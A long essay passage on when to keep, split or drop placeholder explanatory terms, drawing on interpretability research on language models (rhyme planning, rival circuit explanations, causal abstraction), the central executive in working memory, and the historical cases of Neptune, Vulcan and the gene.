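Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the rhyming sound fed into these features, which fed into the ones that produced "rabbit" at the end. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

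The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the original model and added a "green" feature, found in another poem, at one position at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the ending, so that they suited "habit". When the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

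The added word often spoiled the rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model wrote a line ending in "verdant green". The line led up to "green" naturally, which would be hard to explain if the feature only made that word more likely at the last moment. But one line that the researchers count as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

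The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the substitute model may lack the right features, or Haiku may not have chosen its rhyme in advance.

Other models can produce rhymes without relying on the same mechanism. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *What's the plan?*, which uses simpler tests than attribution graphs, reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. The two results may be compatible, because strong steering can make a model use a signal that it normally doesn't use.

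### Is "planning" a mechanism?

"Planning" may describe what Haiku does, which is write lines that lead up to their rhymes, or it may be a claim about how Haiku does it. Removing the word helps separate the two. We could say instead that at the line break, features for possible last words become active, and these features make words that lead up to one of those last words more likely. This version describes parts, activities and an order, and it keeps nearly everything the experiments support.

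This explanation is still a mechanism sketch. The graph doesn't explain what settles the competition between "rabbit" and "habit", or how the model retrieves the features at the line break when it writes the later words, since that depends on attention. "Planning" is a fair description of the behaviour, but it overstates how much of the mechanism is known. It suggests that the model compares whole lines before choosing one, and these experiments provide no evidence that it does.

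Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose a more systematic way to separate such claims. They warn that every result depends on how researchers measure it, and then set out five principles, drawn partly from the history of neuroscience. Turned into questions, the principles can be applied to the rhymes:

| Question | Answer for Haiku's rhymes |
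|---|---|
| Are these the right parts to study? | Uncertain: the features come from a substitute model, and people grouped them by hand |
| Does the model use the information? | Yes: changing the features usually changes the ending |
| What does each part do? | Partly known: the features favour a last word and the words that lead to it |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | Partly known: the rhyming sound leads to candidate words, but the role of attention is missing |
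| What stays the same in other conditions? | Little so far: the features appeared in about half of the poems, and other models differ |

Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go back and forth between the questions, so a failure at the last one can show that they chose the wrong parts at the start. For example, circuits in different models may share an algorithm even if different components carry it out.

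### Too many circuits

A circuit can pass its tests and still have rivals that pass them equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. There are several ways to do this with simpler gates, such as:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

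Both formulas give the same answers through different intermediate steps. To find out which steps their network used, the researchers ran every possible circuit inside it with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one simple behaviour.

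They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They required interventions on the network to have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in all.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't remove the problem of multiple interpretations.

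Méloux and colleagues discuss two kinds of reply. A pragmatic researcher may not care whether an explanation is unique, as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. A stricter researcher can demand more of each explanation, including a causal reason for what it omits. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone would decide between rival explanations, since one with an extra node may be the true one.

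The stricter reply is better for anyone who wants a mechanism, because a circuit that can compute XOR alone may not be what the intact network uses, just as a person who can add on her fingers may be adding in her head. Tests on the intact network should eliminate some of the 85 circuits, but the 159 matches show that even interventions can leave several candidates. The researchers admit that their networks are toys, and nobody has counted all the circuits in a large language model. But the number of explanations grew in every comparison they could make, so it would be rash to assume that the problem disappears with size.

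### When the mapping does the work

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher must first specify which network activity corresponds to which step of the algorithm. The researcher can then replace the activity for one step with the corresponding activity from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This approach is called causal abstraction.

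Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is trivial if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, under fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must form a countable set, as texts do. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and still be able to lead to any output. The network must also have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

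The flexibility of the mapping explains this result. If each layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible mapping can work out any intermediate step from it, even if the network never does. Finding a step this way therefore doesn't show that the network computes it, because the mapping may have done the computation.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that hasn't been repeated. The researchers tried to match this algorithm to language models with random parameters. With a flexible mapping, the interventions had the predicted effect on 100 per cent of the examples not used to train the mapping. The mapping supplied the ability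 that the models lacked, much as a programmer can act as the homunculus by typing in the urgency of each sum.

Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear mappings, which can rotate the activity but can't perform complicated calculations on it. In the largest model tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't. The researchers see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

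A comparison with untrained networks would still help. Simpler mappings became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity of the mapping a match requires provides information about the network, though a match that works equally well on a random network does not. Attribution graphs avoid the most extreme form of the problem because their features correspond to directions in the model's activity, but they may therefore miss information that the model stores in another form.

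### Parts that cover for one another

Removing a part may have little effect because another part takes over. Suppose part A adds 4 points to the score of the right answer. Part B normally adds nothing, but adds 3 points when A is removed. Removing A lowers the score by only 1 point and removing B doesn't change it, so both look unimportant, although removing both lowers the score by 4.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that when they removed attention heads from language models, later components partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. Brains also compensate. When experimenters silence a motor area in one half of the brain of a mouse preparing to move, the area's activity is disrupted but recovers quickly. If they silence the area in both halves, the activity doesn't recover in time for the movement.

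The experiment on mice also shows that researchers can deal with the problem by removing parts together as well as one at a time. In an artificial network, they can also measure the activity just after the part they changed, before later parts compensate. They can't try every combination in a large model, though, so a part that seems to do nothing may be a backup for other parts that they haven't removed along with it.

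A large effect doesn't show that the removed part did the job itself, because removing it can also disrupt its backups. Silencing a particular area immediately stops a zebra finch from singing, yet birds with permanent damage there soon sing again. The sudden loss had disturbed other areas that could produce song without it.

### Finding a part and fixing the behaviour

Replacing activity about the Eiffel Tower with activity about the Colosseum in one part of a model can change its answer from Paris to Rome. This shows that information about the landmark passes through that part at that moment. People often hope to correct a fact by finding where a model stores it, but this result doesn't show that the fact is stored in that part, or that a permanent change there would leave everything else intact.

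*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between locating and repairing, but for actions instead of facts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, operated live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 cases, it produced an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

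The researchers looked for the components responsible and adjusted their strength. They also trained a simple classifier to predict invented actions from the model's activity, then pushed the activity along the direction the classifier found. This second method doesn't locate any component.

| Method | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best adjustment of components | 8.9% | 2.4% |
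| Push along the classifier's direction | 85% | 7% |

At these rates, the adjustment would fix about 29 invented actions in every 1,000 choices and break 16 valid ones, while the push would fix 277 and break 47. But the push explains little about why the model invents actions, and it lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed the list's format. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct. A failed repair doesn't refute every circuit, but this one counts against the idea that a few components cause the error, since the researchers tried many combinations of them.

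### What makes one explanation better?

A standard for circuit explanations must rule out those that only reproduce the right answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. They require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real parts of the model, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could fail. They argue that each network has one ideal explanation of this kind. If they are right, the thousands of explanations of the XOR network show that current tests are too weak to identify it.

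In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask how to choose between explanations that meet these requirements. They begin with a real case in which two research teams gave incompatible accounts of how the same model performs a task. They draw a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and consider three especially useful for deciding between rivals: simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary.

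An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve it. One way to score an explanation is to take the logarithm of the probability it gives the data and subtract its complexity. For example, suppose an account of a circuit gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,024 (−10 in base-2 logarithms) and takes 20 bits to state. Its score is −30. Adding an exception for one awkward prompt raises the probability to 1 in 256 (−8) but takes another 5 bits, so the score falls to −33 and the exception isn't worth adding. An exception that took only 1 bit would have raised the score to −29.

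This gives researchers a way to object to the kind of rescue that kept the theory of limited willpower alive. The objection depends on how they measure complexity, however, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several measures that may rank explanations differently. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, as well as explanations that connect separate observations or appeal to general principles. They favour compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its performance. This is a stricter test than judging whether the explanation looks plausible, because a mistaken explanation would make the proof fail or the bound weak.

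### Agents that explain circuits

Checking circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 84 circuits with 163 components, which perform small tasks such as counting and sorting. The researchers knew what every component did because the networks had been trained to follow programs written in advance.

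The agent receives a circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activity, proposes a role, and writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the proposal fails the test, the agent proposes another role. Khan and colleagues ran this procedure with four language models.

| Model | Correct type of component | Quality of description | Correct account of the task |
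|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

There were only five types to choose from, and 72 of the 163 components were of the same type, so an agent that always chose that type would have scored 44 per cent. The descriptions, which two language models rated from 0 to 1, are a harder test. Qwen classified two thirds of the components correctly but usually couldn't describe what they did.

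The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often when checking those roles, because they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that didn't run, or stopped without a clear result. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded. More recent models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a plausible proposal will still need a test that could refute it.

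Agents may also remember published explanations instead of finding them. Khan and colleagues therefore left out two versions of the task with names like Juana and Kristi, because its circuit is famous. They also tested agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model that nobody had built to follow a known program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, including some that turned out to be redundant. This result is weaker evidence that agents can discover explanations than the scores on the 84 new circuits, because the addition circuit had already been published.

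## Decide whether to keep, split, replace or drop the term

After a person or an AI agent has tested the term, someone has to decide whether to keep, split, replace or drop it.

| Verdict | Test results that favour it |
|---|---|
| Keep | The term has definite jobs, each smaller than the ability it helps to explain, and there is evidence for the part besides that ability |
| Split | The jobs come apart: patients lose one and keep another, or practice at one doesn't improve the rest |
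| Replace | A working model does the job without an inner agent, and there is evidence that its parts exist |
| Drop | Searches that should have found the part have failed, or no result could count against it |

A term with several jobs can get a different verdict for each.

Keeping an empty term can stop inquiry, as Anderson warned about "attention", but dropping a useful one can make people forget the problem it marked. Something similar happened to storage, which theorists lost sight of after Baddeley removed it from the central executive.

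Theorists can limit the damage of keeping an empty term by writing down what would refute it, and of dropping a term by keeping a separate record of the phenomenon. Astronomers once had to decide whether to keep or drop two planets that no one had seen.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's law of gravity predicted. According to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014), the astronomer Friedrich Bessel considered changing the law. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams instead assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and each calculated where the planet should be. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) quotes Le Verrier's view that astronomers should change the law only after every other cause had proved inadequate.

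Johann Galle found the planet now called Neptune from the Berlin observatory on 23 September 1846. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) puts it within 1 degree of Le Verrier's prediction and 10 degrees from Adams's. A random guess around the full 360-degree circle would have come within 1 degree of the planet 2 times in 360, or 1 in 180, and within 10 degrees 1 time in 18.

Mercury had a similar problem. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that it was shifting 38 arcseconds per century more than the known planets could explain. At that rate, the unexplained shift would take about 9,500 years to reach one degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and called it Vulcan. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that Simon Newcomb raised the figure for the unexplained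 shift to about 43 arcseconds per century in 1882.

Observers could check for Vulcan because a planet that close to the Sun should sometimes cross the Sun's face as a dark spot. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list of supposed crossings by such bodies between 1761 and 1865. But according to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), Le Verrier admitted that the object one observer reported was too light to account for Mercury's orbit, yet he went on believing in Vulcan. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without another planet.

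Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so nobody could have distinguished the two cases by his argument alone. His rule about last resorts gave the right answer for Uranus and the wrong one for Mercury. But anyone could have known beforehand that both proposed planets were good placeholders, because astronomers could put a number on the effect each was meant to explain, and a telescope search might fail to find either planet.

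Astronomers could also have lost confidence in Vulcan long before they had a better theory. Suppose someone initially thinks Vulcan is as likely to exist as not, and that each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. After five failed searches, the odds against Vulcan are 32 to 1. If each search had only a 5 per cent chance, the odds against it would be 1.3 to 1. We can therefore conclude little from a failed search unless we can say how likely it was to find Vulcan if Vulcan existed.

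Even if the object reported as Vulcan had been a real planet, it would have been too light to cause the irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Vulcan was proposed to explain. Brain researchers could make a similar mistake. A brain area that becomes active when people do two tasks at once is real, but it may not be what coordinates the tasks.

After astronomers gave up Vulcan, they kept trying to explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that the planet had been proposed to account for. In the late nineteenth century, some looked for hidden matter near the Sun, while others tried to modify the law of gravity.

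### The gene before DNA

The gene was a placeholder that biologists were right to keep. Gregor Mendel explained the proportions of traits in his pea plants by supposing that each plant carries two factors for a trait and passes on one at random. If both parents carry one factor for purple flowers and one for white, and purple hides white, a quarter of the offspring should have white flowers. In 1909 the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" for such factors and deliberately left open what they were.

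In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant showed that biologists could use genes to make testable predictions without knowing what genes were made of. He worked with fruit flies and assumed that genes lie in a line, so that genes farther apart separate more often when parents pass them on. Suppose genes A and B separate in 3 per cent of offspring, and B and C in 5 per cent. Then A and C should separate in about 8 per cent if B lies between them, or about 2 per cent if A lies between the other two. A result of 20 per cent would fit neither order and would count against the scheme.

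In his 1934 Nobel lecture, Thomas Hunt Morgan, who ran the laboratory where Sturtevant made his map, said geneticists still did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious. Ten years later, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that DNA could carry an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another.

In 1913, geneticists could use measurements from two crosses to predict the result of a third. That was a good reason to keep the term "gene", at least for a unit of calculation, even though they could not yet have known that genes are made of DNA.

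Biologists later split the term "gene" as well. Earlier geneticists had used it for the unit of function, the unit of mutation and the unit of recombination. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer found that the stretch of DNA that performs one function is much longer than the smallest piece that can mutate or separate from its neighbours. It can be right to keep a term for forty years and then split it.

### Logie's case for retirement

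In 1996 Baddeley suggested that psychologists might eventually learn enough to do without the central executive. Twenty years later, Logie argued that they had.

Logie argues that the executive's jobs need several functions working together. One such job is producing random letters. Sexton and Cooper built a computer model of random generation in 2014 and concluded that it had to include a range of functions. Logie infers that "executive" may describe how many functions a task needs, rather than something that directs them. He compares the mind to an insect colony, in which specialised groups work together without any insect in charge.

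The weakest step is from "many functions take part" to "nothing coordinates them". Logie acknowledges that computer models of self-organising control have "yet to be fully developed" as an account of the human brain. The comparison with insects also omits how easily people change priorities when told to. Someone told that the digits now matter more than the moving target can adjust on the next trial. Saying that control "emerges" from interacting functions doesn't explain how that instruction changes which function gets priority, so until someone specifies the interactions, "emerges" is as much a filler term as "coordinates".

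Logie keeps the executive as a summary of how well people perform but retires it as a part of the mind. He considers a single limited attention system "extremely useful" for comparing people's maximum capacity. Similarly, someone can treat each colony as a single thing to find out which survives best, but not to find out how a colony works.

### A vacancy that nobody has filled

Hitch and colleagues say it is too early to drop the central executive because nobody has shown how a system without central control would do all the jobs on their long list. They invite proposals for what could fill the role.

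Their own work on the phonological loop supports them. Computer models of the loop can reproduce detailed patterns of errors in remembering a list, such as which items people put in the wrong order. But these models contain no executive control, so even a good one needs further assumptions to explain how people use the loop for reasoning or mental arithmetic.

The executive doesn't meet the same standard, which weakens this argument. Hitch and colleagues say that they can't yet propose a framework for its full range of functions, and a list of unexplained functions doesn't show that one part performs them all. They treat the executive's association with conscious awareness as a sign that it is a single resource, yet they note that the same processes can sometimes run automatically, without awareness.

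Their comparison with a government also risks bringing back the inner viewer. They suggest that the episodic buffer is like a display of the current situation for central management. Dennett had warned that it is futile to look in the frontal lobes for a screen where "the Boss" follows his projects. A display needs no viewer if simple processes respond directly to what is on it, but the theorist then has to specify those processes.

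Experiments have not settled the dispute. Researchers with rival models of working memory have worked together, each predicting the results of the same experiments in advance. Hitch and colleagues describe the outcome as somewhat inconclusive and are not surprised, because the theorists had designed their models to explain the same core findings.

### Vandierendonck's replacement

Vandierendonck specified such processes in *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* (2016). He replaced the executive with three components:

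- a memory for the current task's settings
- a collection of learned rules of the form "if this, then do that"
- an engine that applies the strongest rule matching the contents of working memory

In Vandierendonck (2021), *How the Working Memory with Distributed Executive Control Model Accounts for Task Switching*, he describes a computer version. In one example, the model sees a cue that means "judge the size of the digit", followed by a 9:

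1. A rule matches the cue and puts the goal of judging size into working memory.
2. When the 9 appears, another rule activates the settings for that task.
3. A third rule classifies the 9 as large.
4. The settings link "large" to the right-hand key, so the model prepares that response.
5. The response grows stronger until it reaches a threshold, and the model presses the key 0.91 seconds after the 9 appeared.

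None of these steps requires intelligence. They also suggest how a brain could turn the word "minus" into subtraction, which the experiments on inner speech left unexplained. The word could match a rule that loads the goal of subtracting, and the goal could activate the rules for subtracting.

Vandierendonck tested the model on five sets of experiments in which people switched between tasks or combined them with remembering, and it reproduced the main patterns in each. He concludes that it seems to be the only working memory model that can account for all of them.

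The explanation is weakest on where the rules and settings come from. Vandierendonck loads the rules before each simulation begins. The model can create new ones, but a new rule starts with a strength of 0.05, and each success raises it by only 0.008 per cent of the remaining distance to 1. A new rule would need about 8,000 successes to reach a strength of 0.5, so in a simulated experiment the model relies mostly on the rules he supplied.

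Vandierendonck also made some decisions for the model that people make for themselves. In one experiment, people had to remember items while judging whether digits were odd or even. As the number of judgements rose from four to eight, people sped up from 0.63 to 0.48 seconds per judgement, while the model stayed at about 0.7. In simulations of another experiment, which had strict time limits, he lowered the model's response threshold himself because he assumed participants would decide to answer faster. Without this change, the model often answered too late to refresh its memory. The model can adjust its own threshold after right and wrong answers, but he says this mechanism needs better calibration.

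He also had to choose the model's strategy. People can remember more task names if they group them, so he ran separate versions of the model that formed no groups, groups of two, or groups of three. He then calculated the mixture of the three versions that best fitted the data. Some process in the participants presumably determined when they grouped the names, and the model doesn't include it.

A replacement can also rename the old function without removing it. Monsell and McLaren (2020), in *PEP Does Not Dispense with but Implements Task-Set Reconfiguration*, make this criticism of the model that was supposed to erase the homunculus from memory. In that model, a cue activates a goal, which then favours the responses that suit it. Monsell and McLaren argue that activating the goal is the control process the modellers claimed to do without. They add that how fully people prepare depends on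 how likely a switch is, so the model seems to need a higher level that monitors and adjusts its control.

Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2020), in *Erasing the Homunculus as an Ongoing Mission*, reply that they accept a role for control and that the two sides agree about what the model does but not about what to call it. If so, the label matters less than the missing adjustment. A theorist has replaced part of the executive when fewer of its jobs are left to explain, whether or not the theory still uses the word "control".

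### Buehler's defence

Buehler argues in *The Central Executive System* that the executive is a valid psychological construct. He says that psychologists use switching, maintenance and inhibition to make successful predictions, and that successful explanations are evidence that the things they refer to exist.

Buehler denies that the executive system is a homunculus by comparing it with the digestive system. We may say that a woman is digesting her lunch, but digestion happens inside her and isn't something she does the way she adds two numbers. Likewise, she does the adding while her executive system keeps irrelevant memories from interfering. He admits that some activities, such as changing goals, seem to belong to both the person and the system, and that he has no principled way of telling when this is so.

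He also argues that even if switching and inhibiting turned out to be things the whole person does, psychologists would still have learned which abilities she uses to add and how they interact. That is true, but it weakens his case for the system, because if the explanations would be just as good without an inner executive, their success is not much evidence that there is one.

His weakest step is assigning the three functions to a single system. He describes the functions as independent, which would make it harder to see why they belong together. People's scores on them do correlate, but overlapping processes could explain the correlation.

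### A verdict for each job

The best overall choice is to split the central executive into separate control abilities. Psychologists can keep "executive" as a heading for these abilities, but they shouldn't explain an experimental result by saying that a single executive ran out of capacity unless they have a measure of capacity that predicts interference between tasks they haven't yet combined. The hypothetical planet Vulcan was a better placeholder by this standard because it had a proposed mass and orbit, and the executive currently has no equivalent.

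The executive's separate jobs call for different decisions. Psychologists have already moved storage to the episodic buffer, and can drop the claim that the executive binds colours to shapes when people first see them. Inner speech replaces the executive as the explanation for how people keep their place in a regular sequence. Gating is a promising replacement for the executive in explaining how people decide what to store. Combining two tasks should remain a placeholder, because Alzheimer's patients have a specific difficulty with it and nobody has established why. "Planning" is still too vaguely defined to judge.

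This verdict draws on all four positions. Logie is right about the single controller, and Hitch and colleagues are right that its jobs still need explaining. Vandierendonck offers a way to replace some of them, and Buehler gives good reasons to keep studying the functions. The verdict would change if researchers began using a measure of general capacity to make successful predictions like those Sturtevant made about genes.

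### Four terms compared

The table applies the tests to the executive, ego depletion, the gating model of working memory, and a label such as "Paris" for a feature in a language model.

| Test | Central executive | Ego depletion | Gating model | Feature label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are its jobs definite? | Some are | Yes: worse self-control after hard work | Yes: store some items and protect others | Yes, if it says which texts should activate the feature |
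| Is each job smaller than the whole ability? | Not "planning" or general "monitoring" | Yes for a supply, but something must decide when to save it | Yes | Yes |
| Is there separate evidence? | Little for a single resource | For the effect, but not for a limited supply | Some: the brain structures exist | Only if the label predicts new texts or the effects of changing the feature |
| Is it one thing? | Probably not | Unclear: tiredness or boredom could produce the effect | No: it has several gates by design | It depends partly on the size of the dictionary |
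| Does a working model do the job? | For some jobs | No accepted model of the supply | Yes, after training with rewards | The network runs, but the label may not fit what the feature does |
| Do the parts exist? | Frontal areas affect other areas, but nobody has found a single controller | Nobody has identified the supply | Yes, but their exact role in memory needs more evidence | The direction exists, but may not return after retraining |
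| Verdict | Split | Keep the name for the effect; drop the supply as its explanation | Keep as a candidate mechanism for one job | Keep provisionally; narrow, widen or drop it if tests fail |

Ego depletion can be a real effect even if its supposed cause does not exist. Similarly, Mercury's orbit shifts even though Vulcan, the planet once proposed to explain the shift, does not exist.

### Using a placeholder openly

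Anyone who keeps a placeholder should follow three rules. The "coordinator" that some psychologists propose for doing two tasks at once illustrates them.

1. **List its jobs.** The coordinator's input is two tasks that a person can do separately, together with an instruction about which matters more. Its output is both tasks done at once, with the priority that the instruction gave. The experiments that combined digit recall with tracking already provide a test.
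2. **Say what it may not explain.** A psychologist may not explain poor performance on two tasks by a weak coordinator if that performance is the only evidence of weakness. The coordinator also may not explain why someone does badly at one task alone, or how she understood the instruction.
3. **State what would discharge it.** Logie's suggestion about damaged connections would do this if someone built a model with a separate network for each task and no part that manages them both. The intact model would have to combine the tasks with little loss and respond to a change of priority. Weakening the connections between its networks would have to produce losses like the patients', and scans would have to show that patients with more damage to those connections lose more.
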